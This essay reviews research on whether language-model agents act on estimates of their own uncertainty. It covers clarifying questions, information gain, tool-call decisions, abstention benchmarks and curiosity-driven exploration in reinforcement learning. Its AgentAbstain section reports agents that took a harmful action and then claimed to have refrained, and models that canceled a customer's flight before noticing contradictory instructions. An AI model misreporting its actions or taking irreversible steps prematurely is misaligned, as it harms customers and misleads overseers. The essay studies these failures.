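To test monitoring, each model was given 30 prompts labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been inside the model, with no explanation of the labels. It then had to label new prompts, with chance accuracy at 33%. On factual questions, Gemma scored between 42% and 48% and Llama between 46% and 54%. On the other task, working out what a pronoun referred to, Llama was barely above chance.

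An observer might be able to do this without access to the model's activity. A claim from an encyclopedia makes the false answer more dominant than a claim from Reddit, and the source appears in the prompt. Aoki and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier study that introduced the method. In their stricter test, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from its internal activity, so the text revealed nothing about the target. Four open models showed only small and inconsistent effects. However, this tested whether models can control their internal states, and a model might be able to monitor a state it can't control.

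Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues partly answered this by inserting activity representing the false answer while Gemma read the question, without changing the text. The share of factual questions on which Gemma rated the false answer as highly dominant rose from 17% to 47%. Gemma's labels therefore depend on its internal activity as well as on the wording. But the inserted activity may have had the same effect as a prompt that mentioned Fiat more forcefully, so Gemma could have been rating the content of the prompt rather than its own beliefs.

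The researchers describe their findings as evidence of information processing and don't claim that either model is conscious. They call the evidence for monitoring preliminary and leave open how a model would use monitoring to update its beliefs, which is an essential part of HOT-3. A model that detects whether Fiat or Nissan is dominant detects something about its own state, but it doesn't estimate how reliable it is on questions about cars.

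### How far agents meet the third condition

The strongest evidence for the third condition comes from factual recall. On questions where models differ in what they know, a model's own activity predicts whether it will be right better than another model's activity does. With training, a model can also learn which familiar topics it is good at. Either could give the shop's agent a reason to doubt its own answers in particular, rather than just treat warranty questions as difficult.

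The evidence that confidence is about the agent itself is much weaker for the confidence that drives abstention. Token probabilities are mainly about the answer, and verbal confidence may be mostly a readiness to commit. No experiment here shows that the small self-specific signal Ashuach and colleagues found affects what a model does. Researchers could test this on questions that only one of two models answers correctly, by removing from each model the activity that gives it an advantage in predicting its own success. If that signal guides abstention, each model should become worse at withholding its own wrong answers on these questions, but should still abstain on questions that are hard for both.

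There is even less evidence about plans, because nearly all of these experiments test single answers. An agent that looks something up, asks a customer a question and then acts has to judge whether the whole sequence will work, and its confidence in the sequence could be unrelated to its confidence in any one fact.

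## Clarifying questions and tool calls

The shop's AI agent delays its answer to gather information when it asks a customer which dishwasher they mean or looks up an order. The fourth condition applies to such actions because it requires the agent to weigh what an action would reveal against its drawbacks. The third condition is also relevant, because the agent may be unsure about the customer, the world or itself.

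### What the agent is uncertain about

A clarifying question usually addresses uncertainty about what the user wants. If a customer owns two dishwashers, knowing more about dishwashers won't help the agent work out which one they mean. A tool call often addresses uncertainty about what the model knows, such as the warranty terms of a particular brand, and only this second kind of uncertainty is plainly about the agent.

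Some cases are mixed, though. If the customer writes "DW60", an abbreviation that everyone in the trade understands but the agent has never seen, the agent asks what it means because of a gap in its own knowledge. When the agent looks up whether yesterday's delivery arrived, it does so because no model could have learned this in training.

One way to sort such cases is to imagine a more capable agent in the same conversation. If that agent would also have to ask or look something up, the need comes from the situation; otherwise, it comes from the first agent's own limits.

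By this test, a call to a calculator is the clearest case of self-related doubt. The product of 4,817 and 369 follows from the two numbers, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the calculator. The call is worth making only because the agent is bad at arithmetic. To decide correctly when to call the calculator, an agent needs an estimate of its own ability or a substitute cue, such as the number of digits.

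Cognitive scientists use the term *epistemic action* for anything done to improve the basis for a later choice. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply the idea to language-model agents. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, for example by asking a question. It can transform evidence it has into a more useful form, for example by sorting a customer's orders by date. Or it can probe, changing one thing to see what happens, as when a repairer runs a short cycle to find out whether a dishwasher drains. Liu et al. point out that an action alone doesn't show its purpose. An agent might search the order records because it is unsure, or because it starts every conversation with a search. They therefore want agents to record which decision was pending, what evidence they had before and after the action, and what change they expected.

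### Choosing a question by expected information gain

Suppose a landlord with eight dishwashers in the shop's records asks about the warranty on "my dishwasher". An agent could choose its question as follows:

1. It lists the hypotheses and gives each a probability. Here there are eight, all equally likely.
2. For each question it might ask, it predicts the possible replies and how probable each one is.
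3. It works out what it would believe after each reply. The average fall in its uncertainty is the question's *expected information gain*.
4. It compares the best question's gain with the cost of asking. If the gain is larger, it asks, updates its probabilities and starts again. Otherwise it answers.

We measure information here in *bits*. One bit (0.69 nats) is what you learn from a fair coin toss. The agent starts with three bits of uncertainty, because three perfect yes-or-no questions would identify one of eight machines.

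| Question | How the replies divide the eight machines | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it making a noise? | They don't | 0 bits |
| Is it the one in Mill Lane? | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |
| Is it full-width or slimline? | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| Which year did you buy it? | 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 bits |

If each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.6 bits, the agent should ask about the year and then ask a second question, which gains one bit by separating the last two machines.

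But suppose the landlord bought those two machines on the same day with the same terms. The last question would then identify the machine without changing the answer. An agent will still ask it if its hypotheses are machines, but will stop if they are warranty dates, so whether the calculation gives a sensible result depends on the list of hypotheses the agent starts with.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, treat this procedure as active inference. Their stopping rule is that an agent should take an information-gathering action only if:

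$$I(x; o \mid a) > \lambda\, c(a)$$

- x is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is what the agent would observe.
- I(x; o | a) is the expected information gain, the same quantity as epistemic value.
- c(a) is the cost of the action, such as the number of tokens it uses.
- λ sets how much information a unit of cost is worth.

Dutta and colleagues show that if replies are reliable and the agent has no preference among them, minimizing expected free energy is the same as choosing the question with the largest expected information gain. Statisticians have chosen experiments this way since the 1950s, so an agent that chooses its questions well need not be following active inference. Dutta and colleagues accept this, and present active inference as a convenient way to design agents, not as a rival to reinforcement learning. They also give a version of the rule that replaces information gain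 with the expected reduction in loss. This is the value-of-information rule, and it would stop the agent from asking the landlord a pointless last question.

### Seven models against an optimal questioner

Dutta and colleagues built a test called Optimal Question Asking, which works like the game Twenty Questions. The model has to identify a hidden item from a table by asking about one listed attribute at a time. Some tables contain 25 or 100 real places, cars or animals, with yes-or-no attributes such as whether a place is on the coast. Others contain 100 to 300 invented objects with eight attributes, such as color and shape, that take up to five values each. Because every reply is true, the researchers know which items remain possible after each question.

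They compared seven models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a program that plays perfectly. For yes-or-no questions, the program uses this rule:

$$\text{Cost}(C) = \min_{j}\left(1 + \frac{|C^{yes}|}{|C|}\,\text{Cost}(C^{yes}) + \frac{|C^{no}|}{|C|}\,\text{Cost}(C^{no})\right)$$

C is the set of items still possible, |C| is its size, and j is an attribute to ask about. The formula adds one for the question itself to the average number of questions needed afterwards, and the program picks the attribute that makes the total smallest. A set with one item needs no questions. Two items that some attribute separates need one question, and four items that split evenly twice need two.

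The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the perfect player on both kinds of table. Dutta and colleagues show this gap in graphs of remaining uncertainty but do not give an average number of extra questions. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Models that use expected information gain could still show a shortfall of this kind. The most informative next question isn't always part of the shortest sequence, so an agent that maximized information gain one step at a time could also lose to the perfect player. The models also had to track the remaining items without tools, and a model that chose its questions well but forgot which items it had ruled out would waste questions too. Comparing each question a model chose with the most informative one it could have asked, given the items it believed were left, would separate these explanations.

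A second experiment by the same researchers shows that a question can gain information that doesn't help with the task. A customer wanted a product description and had hidden preferences about its tone, length and format. Each preference had two equally likely values, so asking about any of them gained one bit of information, but the program that checked the descriptions did not check tone. The best-performing questioner gave the most weight to format, less to length and least to tone, and stopped after at most two questions. Its descriptions passed on 9 of 24 new tasks, compared with 1 of 24 when it asked nothing. However, the researchers chose the weights knowing what the program would check, and an agent in a shop would have to work out which details matter.

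Other tests also suggest that language models choose questions less well than an external calculation does. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* had models play a version of Battleship in which they could ask where the ships were. Many models struggled to ask informative questions compared with 42 human players. The researchers added a procedure that estimates expected information gain by sampling possibilities. It raised the expected gain of the models' questions by up to 0.227 bits, and Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, went from winning 8% of its games against people to winning 82%. The model could evidently generate good candidate questions, but it didn't compare them well by itself.

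Models make some use of the replies they get. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that a model is usually more likely to get all the information it needs when it asks, reads the reply and asks again than when it sends the same number of questions in one batch. Its later questions must therefore depend on what it has learned. This requires the model to update on evidence, but not to forecast what each possible question would reveal.

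### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent write down two numbers before each step, because a single confidence score doesn't show whether to ask the user or proceed carefully. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the user's goal is complete, 0.5 if it lacks a detail the user probably cares about, and 1 if it lacks critical details. *Action confidence* is how likely the agent thinks its next action is to help, given its understanding of the task. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

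Matsnev tested this on online shopping tasks and household tasks simulated in text, removing details from half of the tasks. A household task might become "put a mug somewhere". F1 measured how well the agent chose when to ask, and is high only if the agent asks on most of the incomplete tasks and rarely on complete ones. Averaged over five models, the method's F1 on household tasks was 0.68, which was 73% higher than that of a simple method with a single confidence score.

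The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having two numbers, because the new prompt also told the agent to look for missing details and ask when it found them, which the simpler prompt did not. Results also varied widely. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 was nearly always right to ask when it did, but it asked on only 48% of the incomplete tasks. In the shopping tasks, 73% of its requests for clarification came when nothing was missing.

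Only request uncertainty, which is an estimate about the user's instructions, triggers questions. Action confidence is more closely related to the agent's own abilities, but it does not trigger any. The agent therefore meets the first two conditions, because it asks in response to an explicit estimate of uncertainty, but not the third, because that estimate is not about the agent.

### Training with information gain as the reward

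Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, built information gain into training. They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to watch another agent use a shop's tools and decide after each tool call whether to ask the customer something. In training, the researchers had a written statement of what each customer really wanted. The reward for a question was:

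$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\ln P(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation, question, reply}) - \ln P(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation})\Big]$$

P is the probability the small model itself assigns to the text of the true goal, and L is the number of tokens in that text. If the goal has 20 tokens and the reply raises its log probability from −24 to −18, the reward is 0.3. Staying silent earns zero, and a question that lowers P earns a negative reward. The simulated customer revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking anything.

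After training, the model asked fewer questions, down from 4.2 per task to 1.3 with one agent. Across five agents, its questions raised average success from 23.6% without clarification to 27.3%. An untrained model almost five times the size asked twice as many questions, and success was slightly lower than with no questions. When training rewarded only the final probability of the goal, without subtracting the probability beforehand, the questions did more harm than good. This supports rewarding the change in probability, although the tests were small. One of the two test sets contained only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of three percentage points there is one or two tasks.

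The reward depends on the trained model's own probabilities, so training favors questions that reduce *its* uncertainty. But the model can't calculate the reward when it is in use, because that requires knowing the customer's true goal. It has learned to produce questions that would have scored well. It might do this by representing what it doesn't know, or by recognizing situations in which questions earned high rewards during training.

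### When only the teacher measured the uncertainty

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, provide a harder case, because the uncertainty they used in training came from other models. Their starting point is that different models tend to give similar answers to a clear request and different answers to a vague one, such as "Give me some gift ideas". They made their training data as follows:

1. Five large models each answered the same request, and a program grouped answers with similar meanings.
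2. The program calculated the entropy of the groups. If it was at least 0.45, this counted as a vote for asking a question.
3. Another model read the request and judged whether essential information was missing. If its judgment disagreed with the entropy vote, a further model decided.
4. For requests that needed clarification, a model wrote three questions, and a simulated user replied to each. The five models then answered again, and the question that reduced the entropy most became the training example.

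They used about 10,000 examples to train a single model with 8 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Once trained, the model reads a request once and either answers or asks a clarifying question, without consulting the other models or calculating entropy.

An entropy threshold of 0.45 means voting to ask unless all five models agree. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all five answers match and 0.50 when one differs from the other four.

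The five models can also disagree because they don't know the answer. If someone asks who won an obscure engineering award in 2010, five models may give five names, even though the request is clear and asking the user wouldn't help. The model that judges the request in step 3 can catch such cases. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on data that used both entropy and the judge was right about whether to ask on 79.6% of one test set, compared with 74.6% using entropy alone and 73.4% using the judge alone.

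The final model also made better decisions than the system that had produced its training data:

| Correct decisions about whether to ask | ClariLM test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 55.7% | 82.9% | 53.1% |
| The system of several models | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| The trained model | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

A student model can outperform its teachers in this way if their mistakes are fairly random. The random errors mostly cancel out, and the student learns what the requests they queried have in common. Here, those common features must be visible in the requests themselves, because the student sees nothing else.

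Asking clarifying questions in the right cases doesn't show that this model acts on uncertainty. A trainee pharmacist could learn which prescriptions to query by studying those that five senior pharmacists disagreed about. The trainee might then query the right ones, but that wouldn't show that they felt unsure each time, because a missing dose is reason enough to query a prescription.

I think the CLAIM model should get a similar verdict. It may well have an internal signal for whether a request is incomplete, and this may cause it to ask. That would be uncertainty about the user, and reading the wording is a sensible way to detect it. But its training gave it no reason to consult its own knowledge, because the label for each request would have been the same however much the student knew about the subject. The system also did the looking ahead in step 4, before the model was trained, when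 it tried out three questions and compared the results.

To test whether the model represents missing information or only reacts to vague phrases, an experimenter could keep the request "When does the warranty on my dishwasher end?" the same and vary whether the order records before it list one dishwasher or two. A model that represents what is missing should ask which one the user means only when there are two, while a model that reacts only to the wording of the request should behave the same in both cases.

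Matsnev's household agent has the opposite arrangement. When it has to act, for example on an instruction that doesn't say where to put a mug, it estimates how incomplete the instruction is, but someone else set the threshold for asking for help at 0.5. The agent can still be said to act on uncertainty, because it has to judge how uncertain it is, like a new employee whose manager says "call me if you're less than half sure". Changing the threshold changed the behavior as expected, at least for GPT-5.1, which asked on 62% of the incomplete household tasks at a threshold of 0.25 and on 4% at 0.75.

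So for the first two conditions, an outside threshold matters less than an outside estimate. For the fourth condition, the fixed threshold is the problem, because the robot would ask at the same level of uncertainty regardless of whether its owner was standing next to it or asleep, or whether the mug was plastic or a family heirloom.

### Tasks that differ in one detail

Agents with tools can do damage before they discover that they should have held back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act in one version of the task. The other version has a single change, such as to a name in the instruction, a database entry or a tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always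 acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%.

Both versions have the same topic, the same tools and nearly the same wording, so an agent can't succeed just by being careful about bank transfers.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. The models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. If success on the two versions were unrelated, about 48% of pairs would be correct (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average. Being able to do a task evidently did little to help the models recognize when not to do it.

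When a task called for restraint, the agent had to avoid the harmful action and also say that it was holding back. On 17.8% of these tasks, it failed because it took no harmful action but didn't say so. On 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refrained. In one task, seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for booking the replacement contradicted each other.

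The models were best at detecting a missing or failed tool, with 61% of such pairs correct. They got 40% right when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the instructions contradicted themselves. A missing tool limits what the agent can do, but anyone can identify it by reading the list of tools in the prompt. The benchmark measures whether agents detect reasons to stop, most of which don't depend on how reliable the agent is.

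It provides better evidence about the fourth condition. About half of the tasks involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest required only a report. An agent that weighs consequences should be more hesitant about changes. When restraint was called for, the models' replies expressed a refusal 63% of the time if the task involved a change and 62% if it did not. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen it in a tool's output, so the agents often gathered the information but didn't change their plans.

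### Unneeded and missed tool calls

Whether a model needed a tool call depends on what it could have done without the tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this for four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. If it was right all ten times, they classed a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question, and otherwise as necessary. Then they gave the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it used the tool.

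The models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Their counts can be rearranged to show how much each model's behavior depended on its need:

| Model | Called the calculator when it needed it | When it didn't | Searched when it needed to | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
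| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed to. But the differences are mostly modest, and a model's general tendency to use a given tool matters at least as much. Qwen3-8B used the calculator for nearly half of the problems it could reliably solve, but searched for less than a third of the facts it didn't reliably know.

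Requiring ten right answers out of ten exaggerates the number of missed calls. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would fail at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, and the researchers would then count its decision to answer directly as a mistake. Whether that decision is a mistake depends on how many resources a call uses. Similarly, unneeded calls are harmless if calls use no resources.

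Larger models also make both kinds of mistake. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misjudged when it needed a tool on one task, making some unnecessary calls and omitting some necessary ones. Several models used a calculator on nearly every problem in a set of artificial arithmetic questions, apparently just because it was available. They used it even on problems that they could solve alone and on which it made their results worse.

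Searching can also make an agent less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking who will be president of the United States in 2075. No search can answer this, so the expected information gain from searching is close to zero. Across the experiments, search made models more accurate on questions with answers but worse at abstaining on questions without them. They abstained much more reliably when the search results included evidence that there was no answer. This suggests the models relied on the retrieved text to decide when to abstain.

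### What triggers a tool call

In one of the threshold systems that Zhang and colleagues survey, the model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if its uncertainty about the draft is high. They note that most such systems help an agent decide whether to call a tool, but not how to handle errors in the tool's output.

Other researchers have used a model's internal activity to predict whether it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple formula to make this prediction, then used the prediction to write the opening of the model's response, which steered the model toward calling the tool or answering. This balanced accuracy and the number of calls better than instructing the model or having it reason first did. The model's activity therefore contained useful information that the model wasn't using well by itself.

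Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found one direction in each model's activity that indicated whether it needed a tool and another that indicated whether it would call one. The two directions were almost perpendicular near the end of processing, just before the model began its reply. Most of the wrong choices came from what they call a gap between knowing and doing, where the signal of need was right but the decision didn't match it. Fewer came from errors in the signal itself.

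"Knowing" may be too strong a word. The arithmetic problems ranged from simple additions to multiplications with many digits, and it is easy to see which of these a small model will get wrong. A formula could therefore predict the need for a calculator from the model's representation of the problem, without any information about the model's own ability. This would fit with the formula working less well on the factual questions, whose difficulty is harder to see from the wording. The researchers could test this by using only problems that one model solves reliably and another doesn't, as Ashuach and colleagues did for factual recall. If each model's activity still indicated its own need for the calculator, it would contain information about that model's ability.

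Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, changed the text of a model's reasoning instead. They let a model reason about a question, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and let it continue until it answered or called a tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical. Across nine models and two sets of questions, the median difference in tool use between the two versions was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences were 53 to 70 points.

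A statement of doubt can therefore cause a tool call even when it doesn't come from any estimate the model has made. We would expect this if the models had learned to respond to expressions of doubt. The doubts that models write themselves could still come from a real estimate.

A model with a good sense of its own ability should resist the expression of doubt on questions it can answer and accept it on those it can't. Of the decisions that changed, a median of 42% ended up matching what the model could do unaided, only two points more than if the changes had fallen at random. A model that always obeyed the sentence would also score no better than random on this measure, but at a median of 20.6 points these models were far from always obeying. Whether they resisted had little to do with whether they could answer the question. As in Kumaran and colleagues' steering of Gemma 3, manipulating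 expressed or internal doubt changed how often the model held back much more than it improved the choice of when to do so.

The models may have resisted because they were already settled on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted agents' reasoning at 240 points and inserted a sentence in favor of their second-choice action. The more probable an agent's first choice was at that point, the less often the sentence changed it, with a correlation of −0.42. Much of this was because agents become more settled as they reason, and the correlation weakened to −0.18 after controlling for that. The agents and tasks differed from Saxena and Upadhyay's, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result fits Kumaran's finding that readiness to commit and actual reliability can differ.

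### Do agents look ahead?

The clearest examples of looking ahead are systems in which a separate program forecasts what each question would reveal, like the program added to the Battleship players. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same idea to everyday requests. Its travel agent infers a customer's likely preferences from past flights and asks about a preference only if the expected improvement in the booking outweighs the bother of another question. Such a system can meet the fourth condition if we count the program as part of the agent, though the forecasts are about the customer's preferences, not the agent's own reliability.

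For language models acting without such a program, the best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, whose trained model asks fewer and more useful questions, including with unfamiliar agents and in airline tasks it wasn't trained on. Because the improvement carried over to airline tasks, the model probably didn't just learn a habit tied to the wording of shop requests. It might still have learned a general habit of asking when a tool call fails, which would not involve a forecast.

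Most of the other evidence suggests that agents don't look ahead. The models in AgentAbstain were no more reluctant to take an action when it would change something, and some models use a calculator even where it makes their results worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* also found that needless searching was most pronounced when the search results were unreliable. An agent that weighed the value of each search should search less once it noticed that the results were poor. The fourth condition depends on how much the next search is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, so being unsure after poor results is not enough reason to keep searching.

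A direct test would be to tell the shop's agent that the order records are accurate on some days and a year out of date on others, while keeping the customers and questions the same. The agent's doubt about its own memory would not change. On the days with outdated records, an agent that looks ahead should stop searching them for recent purchases and ask the customer for a receipt. An agent that searches whenever its confidence is low would search just as often.

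## Exploration by learning agents

An agent can also be unsure because it has not yet learned how its world works. If the shop gives its AI agent a new guide to fixing leaks, the agent has to send it to some customers to learn how well the guide works. Agents that learn this way are the natural place to look for the fifth condition, that an agent uses the same estimate of reliability for many tasks and updates it with results.

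### Five ways to explore

Suppose the agent has two guides to fixing a leaking dishwasher and receives a score for how well a guide worked each time it sends one. It has trained five models on different samples of past results. They predict scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first guide, and 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6 for the second. The average is 1.0 for both, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. What the agent does next depends on its exploration method. The methods below run from the one that needs no estimate of the agent's own ignorance to the one that depends on it most:

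1. *Random action.* With a small probability, such as 5%, the agent picks a guide at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest predicted score. It keeps experimenting at the same rate however much it has learned.
2. *Novelty bonus.* The agent adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, such as 1/√N for an action it has tried N times. A guide it has sent four times gets a bonus of 0.5, and one it has sent 100 times gets 0.1. The count is only a rough substitute for ignorance, since some things take one try to understand and others take thousands.
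3. *Ensemble disagreement.* The agent adds a bonus that grows with the variance of its models' predictions. The variance is 0.004 for the first guide and 0.4 for the second, so the agent tries the second.
4. *Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling. The agent draws one model at random, giving more probable models a higher chance, and does what that model recommends. If all five are equally probable, it sends the second guide 40% of the time, because only the second and fifth models predict a higher score for it.
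5. *Explicit epistemic value.* The agent calculates how much each action's result would be expected to change its beliefs about which model is right, and adds this to the action's value.

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, treat posterior sampling as a refined kind of random exploration. The method takes uncertainty into account, but the agent doesn't set out to reduce that uncertainty.

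The quantity in the fifth method is *parameter information gain*. The parameters, θ, are the numbers inside a learned model that training adjusts. For an action a and a result o, the gain is:

$$I(a) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\,p(o|a,\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[H[p(o|a,\theta)]\big]$$

The same subtraction gives epistemic value for a hidden state, but here the unknown is which parameters are right. Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with tea. Someone may wonder whether there is milk in the cup, which is a hidden state, or what milky tea tastes like, which is a gap in their model.

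### The noisy television

An agent that explores has to separate its own ignorance from randomness in the world. More data can reduce the first, called *epistemic* uncertainty, but not the second, called *aleatoric* uncertainty. The classic failure to separate them is the noisy-television problem, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) credits to 2018 work by Burda and colleagues. An agent in a maze earns a bonus whenever it predicts its next observation badly. If the maze contains a television showing static, the agent can't predict the next pattern of dots, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching it and stops exploring the maze.

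The shop could have the same problem with a third guide that customers rate at random without reading. In the table below, the five models' predictions of the average score are as close together for the third guide as for the first, but the third guide's individual scores vary far more. If we treat the models' predictions and the noise as normally distributed, with variances V and N, the expected squared error is V + N and the information gain from one result is ½ ln(1 + V/N).

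| | Disagreement (V) | Noise (N) | Expected squared error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guide | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 nats |
| Second guide | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.80 nats |
| Guide with random ratings | 0.004 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.0005 nats |

An agent that seeks prediction error will keep sending the third guide forever, while one that seeks disagreement or information gain will send the second. Disagreement and information gain can also differ. If the second guide's scores became as noisy as the third's, the models would disagree just as much, but one result would yield only 0.05 nats of information because it would be weak evidence about which model was right.

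*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the noisy-television problem in a small experiment. An agent moved around a grid in which half the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half showed noise. With Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward from 1991, which is based on prediction error, the agent's model had an average error of 7.1 on the learnable half. Guessing halfway between black and white for every pixel would give 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing. With Schmidhuber's second reward, which is based on *improvement* in prediction, the error was 2.9.

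Disagreement among models is a partial remedy, because models that have seen enough static all learn to predict its average. But Hou and colleagues point out that methods based on uncertainty can waste a lot of experience before this happens, so they reward learning progress instead. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. If the squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the reward is 0.69. In front of the television, the error stays at 4 and the reward averages zero. In tests with added noise, this agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents using existing methods.

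Active inference does not automatically solve the problem. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, consider an agent that can see exactly which state it is in. For such an agent, the standard formula makes the epistemic value of the next observation equal to the entropy of the next state. Looking at a television that switches at random among eight equally likely channels therefore has an epistemic value of 2.08 nats every time, even if the agent already knows those probabilities. They prove that this term can make an agent keep choosing a worse action indefinitely, even if it already knows all the probabilities and rewards. Parameter information gain avoids this because it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns the probabilities.

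### Active inference agents in reinforcement-learning tasks

Until about 2019, most active inference agents worked only in worlds with a handful of states. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) replaced these agents' hand-written tables with neural networks and added parameter information gain to the agent's goals. On control tasks with continuous movement, the new agent needed about a tenth as much experience as strong *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict the world.

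A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), shows more clearly what information gain contributed. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and receives no reward until it reaches the top. The agent with information gain performed optimally after one trial. A version that sought only reward, and another that sought transitions with a high predicted variance, mostly failed. In Cup Catch, where random movements are enough to find the reward, all three did about equally well.

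The agent also beat soft actor-critic, a standard model-free method, at making a simulated cheetah run and flip. This is poor evidence that the epistemic term helped, because the task gives frequent rewards and requires little directed exploration. The advantage probably came from having a world model, which many ordinary reinforcement-learning agents also have. Tschantz and colleagues built their agent with standard reinforcement-learning tools, including an ensemble of networks.

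Later comparisons have not been much more favorable to active inference. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, and most still depend on a learned world model. Recent work has, however, clarified when the information term helps.

One problem is how much weight to give information gain. Kandemir and Çelikok compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning method whose bonus comes from an optimistic estimate of each action's value. After N tries, the error in an agent's estimate typically shrinks like 1/√N, but parameter information gain shrinks like 1/N. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 makes the error 10 times smaller and the information gain 100 times smaller. An agent that gives information a fixed weight can therefore stop trying an action while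 its estimate of that action is still badly wrong. In one problem with four states, a simplified agent of this kind has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action.

Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably corrects this. But for an agent with one fixed goal, the corrected version's guarantee is no better than Bayes-UCBVI's, and usually somewhat worse.

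*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable but compatible conclusion. It proves that an agent minimizing expected free energy will learn the truth and keep its total losses bounded if it is curious enough. Roughly, there must always be some action whose information gain, multiplied by the weight the agent gives to information, is at least as large as the action's expected loss. If an experiment has an expected loss of 0.2 and yields 0.5 nats, a weight of 0.4 is enough. If it later yields only 0.05 nats with the same expected loss, the weight has to rise to 4. The guarantee therefore requires raising the weight as information becomes scarce, rather than keeping it fixed.

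### Choosing observations that distinguish models

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, add a further kind of information gain, about which of several rules governs the world. Their simulated agent plays a game with three colored balls and can look at only one at a time. It has to name the correct color, but nobody tells it the rule. The color of the middle ball determines which ball to copy: the left one if the middle is red, the middle one if it is green, and the right one if it is blue. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, including the true one, and proceeds as follows:

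1. It chooses where to look and what to answer so as to learn as much as possible about the hidden colors, the parameters of its model and the rule. A wrong answer can be as useful as a right one.
2. After each result, it updates the probability of every candidate rule.
3. When the odds in favor of one rule reach about 9 million to 1 (16 nats), it adopts that rule and starts trying to give correct answers.

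Over 64 games, the agent took an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule. A version that sought information only about the hidden colors took 28.5. A version that sought no information failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games. Each kind of information gain therefore helps this agent, but Friston and colleagues compared it only with reduced versions of itself. A reward planner that knew the same 81 rules would also have had a reason to test them.

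An agent that responds to its whole history could learn which experiments are worth doing at each stage, and a language model with its past results in the prompt has access to that history. Friston and colleagues argue that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the value of an observation changes as the agent learns, so no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture it. Their argument holds for a mapping from the current observation alone.

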